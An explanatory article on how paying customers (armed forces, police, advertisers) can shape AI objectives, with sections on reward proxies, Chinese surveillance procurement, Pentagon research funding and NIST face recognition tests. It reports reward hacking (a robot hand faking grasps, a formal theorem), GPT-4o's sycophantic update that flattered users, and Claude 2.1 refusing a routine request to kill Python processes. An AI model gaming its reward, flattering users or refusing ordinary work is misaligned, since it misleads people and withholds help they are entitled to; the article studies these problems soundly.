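# How surveillance, military and advertising contracts can shape the objectives of AI systems

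## How a customer's demands can reach a model's objective

The customers of AI companies include armed forces, police and intelligence agencies, and advertisers. Like buyers of ordinary software, they can ask for features, but they can also influence the system's objective. This is a quantity chosen by the developers, such as predicted clicks or human approval of an answer, which an automatic procedure adjusts the system to increase. The system's behaviour comes from this procedure rather than from rules the developers write out, so anyone who influences the choice of objective also influences how the system behaves in situations that no contract mentions.

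Developers use an objective both to train a system and to choose the version that scores best from several they have built. The second use is easy to overlook because it requires no change to the training.

### From data to product, and where customers come in

The steps are easiest to follow for a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers first collect data, mostly text, and train a model to predict what comes next in it. The resulting model predicts text well but is a poor assistant. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, which has had only this first stage of training, names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which has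 had further training, gives only Bush's name and the dates of his two terms.

A customer can influence this stage by supplying data. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, US defence officials were discussing military versions of commercial models that would learn from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Existing models could read classified material when answering questions but did not learn from it. The Pentagon would still own the data, and it planned to try unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite images.

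This further training is called post-training, and Lambert divides it into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference fine-tuning, people compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model until the reward model scores its answers highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer, as it can with a sum or a piece of code. Developers combine several such scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules and whether users like the answer, and explains that the "relative weighting" of these signals shapes the model's behaviour.

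Post-training also teaches a model what to refuse. Lambert attributes the balance between caution and usefulness partly to the guidelines a developer's staff use to choose training data, and a customer can negotiate over those guidelines. The legal publication Lawfare describes US government contract language that would forbid AI systems from refusing analyses because of a supplier's "discretionary policies". A company could comply by retraining the model or, more cheaply, by changing the system around it.

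Developers compare candidate models before release, so a customer who sets one of the tests influences which version they choose. OpenAI's engineers, for example, test many small training changes separately and combine them into one model. They run that model through stored test sets and safety checks, let experienced staff talk with it, and then give it to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage they study.

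Pentagon contracts can give the military a way to influence how AI companies develop their models. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, partly so that the companies would better understand national security needs. The money pays for prototypes, which directs engineers' time towards some problems rather than others. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the contract papers, which the outlet obtained by suing. They allow the military to give the companies benchmark datasets (fixed sets of tasks with a way of scoring the answers) and briefings on missions and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". They also mention "iterative refinement" of models for intelligence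 analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Intercept's reporting does not establish whether any company went on to train a model towards a military benchmark.

A company that deploys a model usually adds a system prompt, which is standing instructions placed before the user's own words, and filters that catch some requests and answers. In 2023 Anthropic's Claude 2.1 declined to explain how to "kill" Python processes on a server, a routine way of stopping programs. Lambert warns against blaming training alone for such refusals, because deployment settings play a part. A customer who persuades the company to rewrite the prompt or drop a filter changes the product's behaviour without changing the trained model.

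Customers still have influence after a model is released. An advertiser who pays per click gives the developer a running count of clicks with a price attached, which makes a very convenient objective. A customer can also leave. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, as saying that about 90% of the work had moved. Anthropic had insisted on contract limits on mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous weapons. The buyer chose among suppliers much as a developer chooses among versions of a model, so its choice mattered even if nobody retrained Anthropic's models, and other suppliers could see what happened.

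### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Nobody at any of these steps can directly measure what people care about, such as a truthful answer or a well-informed decision. Developers instead measure a proxy, something countable that usually goes along with the real aim. For example, they use human approval to estimate quality and clicks to estimate interest.

The problem with proxies is known in economics as Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The better-known wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how this usually happens in systems that learn from rewards. Pursuing the proxy at first improves the true result as well, but past some point further training makes the true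 result worse even as the proxy score keeps rising. The paper reports this pattern with high probability across a wide range of environments and pairs of proxy and true reward. It also derives training methods that provably avoid the decline, which is therefore not inevitable in every setting.

The problem is hard to catch because real performance improves at first along with the reward, so early results look good. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of training that pushes too hard on a learned reward, mentions an older example in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball, because the human judges rewarded the look of a grasp. Lambert regards over-optimisation as unavoidable in preference training, because the reward model is only an approximation. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as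 the model drifts from its starting version. This limits how far a bad proxy can change the model but doesn't fix the proxy.

OpenAI ran into the problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. It had done well on prepared tests, and trial users had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive user signals. The company began withdrawing the update within days. It said the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding this behaviour in check. No outside customer had asked for the changes, but a paying customer's measure would be added in the same way, as another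 weighted signal.

### What happens to the work that nobody measures

Economists have studied a version of this problem in ordinary employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines how a principal pays an agent who has several tasks and limited attention. Its opening example is paying teachers by pupils' test scores. Critics expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of whatever the test covered. Factory piece rates raise a similar worry, because workers paid by the item may neglect quality or wear out the machines.

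Their cleanest result concerns a building contractor working on somebody's home. The contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the owner can measure, and care (courtesy, attention to detail, helpful advice), which nobody can measure. Without care, the job is worth nothing to the owner. How burdensome the contractor finds the job depends only on the total attention given, and up to some limit the contractor is content to work without extra pay. If the owner pays a fixed sum plus any bonus for punctuality, the contractor gives all attention to punctuality, because care earns nothing extra, and the job becomes worthless. With no bonus, the contractor has no reason to favour either task and will divide the time as the owner asks. The best contract of this form therefore pays only a fixed wage, even though punctuality can be measured.

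This result depends on the tasks competing for attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the case for rewarding the measured task gets stronger when doing one task makes the other easier. Besides changing pay, they suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A rough counterpart in AI would be a separate model for a military customer.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) extended the comparison to machines. A reward function, like a contract, leaves out much of what the people behind it value. Wang and Huang (2026) later formalised the idea as a theorem in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Suppose a fraction a of a system's behaviour follows its evaluation and the rest follows what its developer values. A quality that the developer values at w and the evaluation rewards at r has an effective weight of ar + (1 − a)w. A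 quality outside the evaluation has a weight of only (1 − a)w. If a = 1/2 and w and r are both 1, the measured quality has a weight of 1 and the unmeasured one has a weight of 1/2. Given a fixed budget of effort and diminishing returns, the system shifts effort away from qualities the evaluation misses.

Wang and Huang expect the gap to widen for systems that use tools, because pairs of tools can interact in ways that also need checking, and ten tools make 45 pairs.

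The theorem assumes that each quality depends on its own separate effort, but training does not always work that way. Lambert recounts an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to follow street directions given as compass points. Reinforcement learning on that task also raised accuracy on an untrained version with left and right turns, from 80.8% to 91.8%. Training by imitation on the same task cut accuracy on the untrained version to 1.3%. Training a model to pass a customer's test can therefore improve or severely damage abilities the test does not measure, and the theorem alone is not enough to predict which will happen.

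The customer pays a company, whose managers decide what engineers work on, and the company trains a model. Both the company and the model are agents, and either can come to focus more on the measured task.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer ranks candidate versions of a product by U + λR, where U is value to users, R is revenue from a paying customer, and λ (lambda) is the weight the developer gives to revenue. Version A has U = 10 and R = 2. Version B is a little worse for users but earns more, with U = 9 and R = 6.

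| λ | Score of A (10 + 2λ) | Score of B (9 + 6λ) | Developer ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9 | A |
| 0.1 | 10.2 | 9.6 | A |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 10.5 | either |
| 0.5 | 11 | 12 | B |
| 1 | 12 | 15 | B |

The scores are equal when 10 + 2λ = 9 + 6λ, or λ = 1/4, and B scores higher when λ is above that. This can happen without anyone wanting a worse product. Everyone involved may sincerely put users first, since even at λ = 1/2 a unit of user value counts twice as much as a unit of revenue. λ doesn't have to appear in any document either. A manager who compares the two versions and rejects A because it earns too little has acted as if λ were above 1/4.

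The example generously assumes that the developer knows U. In practice, the developer can count revenue in dollars but has to estimate user value through proxies. Suppose B's true value to users is 7, but the tests miss part of the harm and give it a 9. At λ = 1/2, the developer ships B because it scores 12 to A's 11. With the correct value, B would have scored 10, and the developer would have shipped A.

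*Incentive-Aware Multi-Fidelity Optimization for Generative Advertising in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that sets how strongly two advertisers influence a chatbot's answers. The researchers kept both advertisers' weights at 1 and changed only the users' weight. When the users' weight was 0.2, the winning setting gave users a utility of 60.02, the lowest of the available settings. When it was 5, the winning setting gave them 65.62, the highest.

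A better design can reduce the trade-off. A version C with U = 10 and R = 6 would beat both A and B at every positive λ. *Token-Level Advertising* (2026) reports a similar result. Its new way of letting advertisers bid brought in the most revenue of the methods compared, while answer quality matched the best of the others. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) includes user utility in the pricing objective, so that heavy-handed promotion costs more or loses the auction. In both cases the researchers decided how to score the user's side, so the design protects users only as far as that score reflects their interests.

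### Four levels of evidence

A leaked request is poor evidence that a model changed, and a changed model is poor evidence that a customer asked for it. Claims about customers' influence need sorting by what they establish:

1. A customer asked for something, in a memo, a draft clause or a meeting.
2. The parties signed a term.
3. The developer changed the system: its data, its rewards, its filters, or the choice of version.
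4. The system's behaviour changed, as a comparison on the same tasks would show.

Each level can occur without the one before it, and may not lead to the next. A developer hoping for a contract may adjust a model that no customer has mentioned, and a company may sign a term and never build anything to meet it. Lambert notes that finished models also vary from what their developers set out to make. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for models with "minimal refusal rates". This request belongs to the first level, since OpenAI denies having signed it and the text under the same heading in a later contract is blacked out.

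Leaks, lawsuits and press releases sometimes reveal requests and contracts, but what happens afterwards mostly stays inside the company or the agency. The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages on the four Pentagon deals, but officials had removed the descriptions of later deliverables, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI developers on disclosure, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data among the most opaque subjects. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford's yearly AI Index, adds that most developers keep their training code private and that many offer their models only through a controlled online interface. Outsiders can test the answers these models give but can't inspect how the models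 produce them.

Outsiders cannot test the answers of a model on a classified network. Jack Shanahan, who led the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told DefenseScoop that officials owed the public a more straightforward account of how they would work with the four companies on testing. Sellers may not know how their models are used either. According to The Intercept, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said when asked that he did not know whether the company's tools had played a part in a particular US airstrike on Iran.

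It is even harder to establish what caused a change. If a chatbot refuses less in June than it did in May, users cannot tell from its answers whether the company retrained the model, rewrote the system prompt or loosened a filter, let alone who wanted the change. Finding out would require testing both versions of the chatbot with the same questions and checking the developer's records. OpenAI had everything it needed to do this when GPT-4o became sycophantic, but a week after the launch it could still offer only an "early assessment" of which changes were responsible.

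## How surveillance and defence buyers steer data and research

A buyer can influence an AI system years before anyone trains it. Developers need training data and problems that somebody will pay them to solve, and police forces and defence ministries supply a lot of both. This early stage is easier to study than later ones because researchers can read procurement notices, software registers, patents and calls for grant proposals.

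### Police video as training data

A developer of face recognition needs many pictures of the same people from different angles, and street cameras provide them. In China the police run large camera networks and hire companies to analyse the footage, which gives the companies access to data they could not easily collect themselves. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) describes a contract from August 2018 in which a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system able to store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

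The three economists wanted to know whether this access also helps companies make products for other customers, an effect known as a spillover. A company can use the same data more than once. A company that trains a model to follow a person across several street cameras can also adapt it to follow shoppers around a store. If the law or the contract stops the company from reusing the footage, it may still be able to reuse the trained model.

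A police contract can also hold back a company's other products by taking up its engineers' time. To set out these effects, the economists treat a company's output of commercial software, q, as a function F(g, p, s, n). Here g is government data and p is private data. The s stands for things that police and commercial projects can share, such as tools for managing data, and n for staff and equipment that only one project can use at a time. Extra government data then changes q, per unit of data, by

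∂F/∂g + (∂F/∂p)(Δp/Δg) + (∂F/∂s)(Δs/Δg) + (∂F/∂n)(Δn/Δg).

The ∂F/∂g term is the direct benefit of the data. The p term is negative if the company collects less private data because it has police data, and the n term is negative if police work takes staff away from commercial work. The s term is positive if handling so much video leads the company to build better tools. Theory alone does not determine whether the total is positive, so the economists set out to measure it.

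The economists identified 7,837 Chinese face recognition companies and matched them to almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. Chinese companies have to register new software and major upgrades with a ministry, so the economists used the register to count each company's products. They labelled 13,000 products by hand and trained a neural network to sort the rest by intended customer. A "visual recognition system for smart retail", for example, counted as commercial.

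The economists compared companies whose first government contract came from the police with one another. Comparing them with companies that had no police contracts would be misleading, because the police may choose companies that were going to do well anyway. The economists called a contract data-rich if the local prefecture (roughly, a city and its surroundings) had more high-resolution cameras per resident than the median at the time, and data-poor if it had fewer. They compared each company's output before and after the contract. The table shows the additional products released by three years after the contract, adjusted for each company's usual output and for trends common to all the companies.

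| Intended customer | After a data-poor contract | After a data-rich contract | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 5.8 | 7.7 | 1.9 |
| Government | 5.6 | 8.5 | 2.9 |

The economists attribute only the differences to data. These differences equal a 20% rise in commercial software and a 52% rise in government software over the level before the contract. Most of the growth in the table also followed data-poor contracts, and could come from the money, the reputation or the kind of company that wins police work. The commercial difference was about 1.0 product after one year, 0.5 after eighteen months and 1.9 after three years. Its standard error at three years implies a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

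### Whether the data caused the extra software

The data-rich contracts did not go to companies at random. The companies that won them were older on average and had already released more software, about 27 products against 21. The method compares each company with its own past, so fixed differences like these can't explain the result, but it could still be explained by the stronger companies already increasing their output faster. Beraja and colleagues found no sign of that in the two years before the contract, and their estimate hardly changed when they allowed better-funded and more productive companies to follow a different trend.

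A heavily surveilled city might also offer companies other advantages, such as greater wealth or more demanding work, so the economists controlled for local income, contract value and the wording of the contract's tasks. To check for political connections, they dropped contracts with Beijing and Shanghai and, in a separate test, contracts in a company's home province. They also looked at subsidiaries whose parent company already had a government contract, since another police client should improve their reputation less. The effect remained in every test.

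Access to data is the most plausible explanation for what the economists found, but they measured it by counting cameras. They had no record of what footage a company received, or whether it trained a commercial model on it. Companies with data-rich contracts also released more software for storing and moving data, so some of the benefit may have come from learning to handle large datasets. The economists think this accounted for little of the benefit, because controlling for companies' earlier work on such tools barely changed the estimate.

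The economists' neural network is another source of error, as it identified the intended customer correctly in only about 72% of test cases. It probably labelled some police products as commercial. But such errors would explain the whole commercial difference only if about two in five of the extra government products had been labelled commercial (1.9 out of 1.9 + 2.9). That seems unlikely, since the result held when the economists kept only the products classified with more confidence.

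### Protests, purchases and later products

Police purchases depend partly on local politics. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched police contracts to a database of protests, public demands and threats. There were 9,267 incidents between 2014 and 2020, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China’s authoritarian regime stay in control*. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more face recognition in the following quarter. Purchases had been only slightly higher before the unrest, and the association faded in later quarters. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras.

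A fast-growing city might have both more protests and a larger police budget, so a correlation between unrest and police purchases doesn't show that one causes the other. To address this, the economists looked for unrest that was partly due to chance. Thunder or poor visibility can affect whether people gather on a day when protests are happening elsewhere in China. If local weather affects police purchases only through unrest, purchases that follow weather-related unrest are a response to it. An automatic procedure selected the best predictors from 18 weather measures and their combinations. This method gave an effect of 0.35 to 0.38, but the procedure splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 splits was 0.24. The evidence that police purchases respond to unrest is therefore stronger than the evidence that the effect is as large as 0.35. The method also relies on combining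 weather with unrest elsewhere, because weather alone predicted local unrest poorly.

The police had some reason to keep buying face recognition. In prefectures where they had already bought one standard deviation more of it, weather that usually favours protest had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Purchases by other local agencies made no clear difference.

The economists then followed companies that won politically motivated contracts, which they defined as contracts from police in prefectures with above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Within two years of their first such contract, companies had released about 10 more products (a rise of 49%), including commercial software. This figure is the total change after a contract, while the 1.9 products in the earlier study is the difference between data-rich and data-poor contracts, so the two aren't comparable. Companies also became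 three times as likely to begin exporting, though from a low base, as the economists found only 176 export deals among all 7,837 companies.

Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed the political motive. A police force may buy cameras after a protest because of the protest, or because a purchase already planned for ordinary crime went through. Using weather to predict the unrest gave similar results, which makes coincidence less likely but doesn't show what officials wanted the software for. The products are clearer evidence of what the buyers wanted, since companies released more government software with surveillance functions after these contracts.

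When the economists tested whether political demand distorts innovation, they found that politically motivated contracts led to at least as much commercial software as other police contracts, and that companies without contracts did not suffer. This is reassuring about the amount of innovation, but counting products doesn't show what kind they are. A company might release as many commercial products as before while more of them track people. *Data-intensive innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2021), an earlier version of the data study, said that a surveillance state's demand for AI could distort innovation and crowd out other work even while promoting growth.

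Recent work on Germany gives another reason not to assume that more products mean more invention. Arrieta Vidal and Zavala (2026), in *Public Procurement, the Nature of Innovation, and Growth*, studied German companies in general, not AI developers. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure to public contracts was associated with a fall of 0.20 percentage points in the introduction of products new to the market and a rise of 0.38 points in revenue from existing products. They suggest that a contract rewards a company for delivering what the buyer specified, which makes trying something new less worthwhile. These results are compatible with the Chinese ones, because a police contract could help a company sell face recognition to many kinds of customer while giving it less reason to work on anything else.

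Spillover through data may also be weaker when the buyer keeps control of the data, as the Pentagon plans to do with classified training data. Companies could still gain experience and better tools, but they would have less freedom to use the data or the resulting models in ordinary products.

### Computer vision papers and surveillance patents

Companies that analyse video draw on methods from academic computer vision, the study of how computers interpret images. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined this connection in *Nature* in 2025. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, which carries the publisher's press release, the study covered more than 19,000 papers from a leading computer vision conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cite them.

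The researchers read a random sample of 100 papers and 100 patents and found that 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans. ScienceBlog's *Computer Vision Research Fuels Mass Surveillance Machine* adds that 71% of the papers and 65% of the patents dealt explicitly with human bodies or body parts, and 18% of the papers with spaces such as homes, offices and streets. 404 Media's *How the “Surveillance AI Pipeline” Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, which covered an earlier version of the study, reports that the researchers searched the rest of the collection automatically for a list of words connected with surveillance. By this measure, the number of papers cited in surveillance patents rose more than fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

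The hand-read percentages are precise enough for the argument, since a sample of 100 gives a margin of about six points around the 90%. Their meaning is less clear, because extracting data about humans is not the same as surveillance. A car has to detect pedestrians to avoid hitting them, and a medical system may have to measure how a patient walks. Even software that is plainly for tracking people can have a benign purpose. For example, one product that *AI-tocracy* classed as having a surveillance component helps parents find lost children.

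Luca Soldaini, one of Kalluri's co-authors, answered this objection when he spoke to 404 Media. He argued that driverless cars record pedestrians who never agreed to it, and that police have asked for such footage as evidence. This is a fair point about what can happen to the data once it exists, but it doesn't show that the police influenced the research on pedestrian detection.

A narrower definition gives a very different figure. *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations* (Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham, 2022) found that only 5.5% of about 260,000 English-language computer vision papers from 2015 to 2019 mentioned a surveillance task. It counted six tasks, including face recognition, crowd counting and recognising the same person on different cameras. It left out general methods, such as object detection and removing noise from images, which are just as useful outside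 surveillance.

Both studies can be right about what they counted. Much of their disagreement is over general methods, which the word "object" makes hard to classify. ScienceBlog quotes a paper that uses "moving object" for people as well as vehicles and animals. Kalluri and colleagues regard such language as a way of hiding surveillance, and a search for named surveillance tasks could easily miss the paper. But a method that works on any moving object can also count cattle. The 90% figure is too inclusive to show who influences research, while the 5.5% figure probably leaves out some work done with surveillance in mind.

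Neither figure measures a buyer's influence. Patents cite research that has already been published, so a company may have found a use for a paper that its writers never considered. The rise in papers cited by surveillance patents also partly reflects the growth of computer vision. Acharya and colleagues provide a better test of whether demand drew researchers towards surveillance, because they measured surveillance research as a share of the field. In China the share was 6% in both 2015 and 2019, although police purchases of face recognition grew steadily in those years. If the purchases influenced research, they did so in particular specialities. Worldwide, the number of papers on recognising a person across cameras rose from 150 in 2015 to almost 600 in 2019, and Chinese researchers wrote 56% of the papers on this topic over that period.

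### Military aims in calls for basic research

Defence ministries can influence research more directly, by paying for it. The Pentagon was arguably the first major investor in AI and is still by far its largest buyer in the US government. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) puts the potential value of AI contracts at $138 million for the health department and $45 million for NASA, and concludes that growth in defence spending has made all other agencies a "rounding error".

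Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024), in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, studied how the Pentagon describes the research it wants. They collected 7,187 documents from its grant calls between 2007 and 2023, used software to search and group them, and read a selection closely. They interpreted revealing examples and did not try to count how many calls had military aims.

The Pentagon defines basic research as the pursuit of knowledge without specific applications in mind. The call for the 2024 Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, a grant for university scientists, repeats this definition and invites "blue sky" ideas. But the work must also relate to long-term national security needs, and the programme's aims include new military capabilities and training students for defence jobs. In another call, for historically Black colleges and universities, the Army asked for work on laser sensing that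 could help artillery find targets. A third call for basic research concerned an "Internet of Battlefield Things".

The Pentagon provides 42% of research funding at Carnegie Mellon University, which by default accepts such money only if its staff remain free to publish. Widder and colleagues think the label "basic" also gives researchers some moral comfort by letting them regard their work as separate from its use in war. Applicants learn to describe problems as the Pentagon sees them because this improves their chances of funding, and they may come to depend on the next grant. Gururaja acknowledges that military funding partly supports his own work.

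It is plausible that applicants write what a funder wants to read and then do much the same research anyway, and a study of funding calls can't rule this out. Basic and applied research together also receive less than 10% of the Pentagon's research and development spending, and basic research gets about a third as much as applied.

Some funding calls, however, leave researchers little room to continue their existing work. In 2010 DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, announced a programme called Mind's Eye to develop a camera that could recognise and report actions that mattered in military operations, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint or a person leaving a building. The camera also had to learn what was normal in a scene and alert soldiers to activities of interest. A team that accepted this money would need examples of those actions and a way to score whether the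 camera had recognised them. The military's idea of what deserves attention could therefore enter the training data and the objective, although the call doesn't show what any team eventually built.

### Whether funders lead or follow

Funders may simply follow research that is already under way, adding a method to their next round of calls after hearing about scientists' progress with it. Widder and colleagues found a good deal of evidence for this. Several techniques appeared in the calls shortly after academics became excited about them. When officials revised a social science call in 2013, they changed "belief formation" to "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm then in fashion.

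The history of deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks that underlies most current AI, supports the same view. In a 2018 call for research, Pentagon officials complained of the method's "crippling fragility", and several calls ruled it out altogether. Their attitude changed only around 2020, after deep learning had transformed computer vision. The Pentagon's calls for basic research therefore did not lead academics to the most important method of the period. Widder and colleagues themselves describe the influence as mutual, with the Pentagon and academics each recruiting the other to their own plans.

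The same explanation works less well for the Chinese companies. A general advance in face recognition reaches every city, and the economists' method removes the effects of changes that reach all cities or companies at once. Such an advance would not explain why police in one prefecture bought more after local unrest, or why companies working where there were more cameras later released more software.

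American officials seem to have followed academics on methods but to have had more say over what the methods were for. For example, in 2016 the neuroscience topic of the Vannevar Bush fellowship included devices connecting brains to machines, to help people recover from traumatic brain injuries. In later calls, as interest in AI spread from outside the Pentagon, officials gave the same kind of device a military purpose of their own, which was to connect soldiers to AI systems.

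Funders can also change how researchers judge success. Widder and colleagues cite work by Gururaja and others on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. The Pentagon once gave researchers in this field long-term support without demanding quick results, then moved towards funding that depended on benchmarks. According to that work, the change affected the field's direction and culture. A shared benchmark can influence even researchers who never apply for defence money, because they need a score on it to compare their systems with other systems.

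## Accuracy tests for face recognition

Developers of face recognition have had a shared benchmark since the 1990s. US agencies that wanted to use the technology paid for the early tests and later supplied millions of photographs. They also published the methods and scores, so outsiders can see how developers come to treat a buyer's test as their objective.

### From drug enforcement to border control

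In 1992 the US Defense Department's counterdrug technology office set up the Face Recognition Technology (FERET) programme, according to Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002). The history *Mr Interdiction, the 1980s War on Drugs, and Building Future Infrastructure* links this work to the War on Drugs and a growing demand to monitor people on the move without stopping each one.

The FERET programme collected pictures of faces between December 1993 and August 1996. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, now distributes them. NIST's *Color FERET Database* says the pictures are for developing, testing and evaluating algorithms. The Army Research Laboratory ran the early tests, and DARPA was the sponsor. Phillips, Rauss and Der (1996), of the laboratory's Target Recognition Branch, reported on the tests in *FERET (Face Recognition Technology)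 Recognition Algorithm Development and Test Results*.

Phillips later ran tests at NIST. In 2002, NIST evaluated systems from 14 vendors under a mandate in the USA Patriot Act, the security law Congress passed after the September 11, 2001, attacks. DARPA and the counterdrug office took part again. NIST reported that the technology had advanced significantly in the two years before the test.

As the tests grew, their images came increasingly from routine government work. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) used 26.6 million photos of 12.3 million people. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on police mugshots, visa photos, photos from applications for immigration benefits, and photos of travellers entering the country. In a 2021 report, NIST thanked the US border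 agency for its support and other Homeland Security offices for image data.

These agencies therefore strongly influenced which faces the tests used. Most of the 2019 images were portraits that met official standards for lighting and pose, although the border pictures were of lower quality. Grother and colleagues used no images from the internet or surveillance video.

### How the tests count errors

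A face recognition algorithm turns each photo into a list of numbers and compares two lists to produce a similarity score. The system declares a match if the score reaches a threshold, which the operator sets. Two kinds of error follow:

- The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold.
- The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two photos of the same person that score below it.

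Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches. An operator can trade one error for the other without retraining the model, whereas a better algorithm can reduce both.

These two rates describe one-to-one comparison, as when a traveller's face is checked against a passport photo. In a one-to-many search, the system compares one face with a collection of photos, called a gallery, and NIST counts errors per search. A search produces a false positive if the person is not in the gallery but somebody else's photo reaches the threshold. It produces a false negative if the person is in the gallery but the system fails to return their photo.

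A larger gallery gives the system more chances to make a mistake. If each comparison has an independent probability m of a false match, the probability of at least one false match in a search of N faces is 1 − (1 − m)^N. With m at 1 in 100,000 and a gallery of 10,000 faces, this is about 9.5%. A threshold that suits a passport gate would therefore flag nearly one in ten innocent people on a street. The formula doesn't fit every product, since Grother and colleagues found several algorithms whose false positive rate hardly changed with the size of the gallery.

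Police investigators often use no threshold. The system returns a set number of the most similar faces, such as 50, and a person reviews them. Every search for somebody who is not in the gallery then returns only wrong candidates, so the result depends heavily on the reviewer.

### How a ranking becomes an objective

A vendor could win a test that counted only correct matches by lowering its threshold until almost every pair matched. NIST prevents this in its main one-to-one comparisons. For example, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that when NIST compares airport entry photos with reference portraits, it sets each algorithm's threshold so that the overall false match rate is 1 in 100,000. It then measures how many true matches each algorithm misses.

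This gives developers one number to reduce. In 2019 Grother and colleagues wrote that "a prime incentive" for developers in NIST's tests was to reduce false negatives overall. NIST also publishes a ranking for investigative searches. It uses no threshold and depends only on whether the right person appears high on the list of results, so false positives don't affect the score.

According to Neurotechnology, a vendor, companies may enter new algorithms every three months, and 267 vendors had entered 728 algorithms in the one-to-one test that began in 2017. A company can build several versions, enter the most promising, study its score and try again, so the test can guide its choices even if nobody trains on NIST's images. The evidence that companies tune their algorithms to the test comes mostly from these incentives and from their sales material.

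Vendors' marketing material relies heavily on rank. ROC (2025) used its results to call itself the leading American-made option for border checks and large investigative searches. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced that it came first in most of NIST's one-to-many scenarios, including a search of 12 million people's mugshots. In Biometric Update's *Newer algorithms join incumbent facial recognition developers among accuracy leaders*, a vendor pointed out that NIST sorted its accuracy leaderboard primarily by a test matching visa photos with border photos. A company that mainly sells to shops or police forces still has a reason to do well on that test, because its customers see the same leaderboard.

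### A watchlist example

Suppose 1,000,000 people walk past a police camera and 100 of them are on a watchlist. The police can choose between two settings.

| Setting | Wanted people detected | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1 false alert per 1,000 others | 90 | about 1,000 | about 8% |
| 80% detection, 1 false alert per 10,000 others | 80 | about 100 | about 44% |

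The first setting finds ten more wanted people than the second but produces about 900 more false alerts. It is the better choice only if finding one more person is worth at least 90 false alerts, each of which may lead officers to stop an innocent person. That might be true when the wanted person is a murder suspect. But a vendor ranked only on detection has no reason to prefer the second setting, even if the police or the public would.

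London's police have a false alert rate well below both of these. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported 10 false alerts from more than three million faces. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists a January 2026 deployment in Ilford where about 18,000 faces were compared with a watchlist of 16,843 people, producing 12 alerts, all of them correct. The threshold was a similarity score of 0.64. Each developer has its own scale, and NIST warns against reading similarity scores as probabilities, so 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance of a match.

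Most alerts can be wrong even when the false alert rate is very low. In a six-month trial at London railway stations, the British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces and got one alert, which was false. The trial cost more than £320,000, according to Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*. The false alert rate was very low, but the cameras evidently found nobody on the watchlist, and laboratory tests can't predict how many wanted people will walk past.

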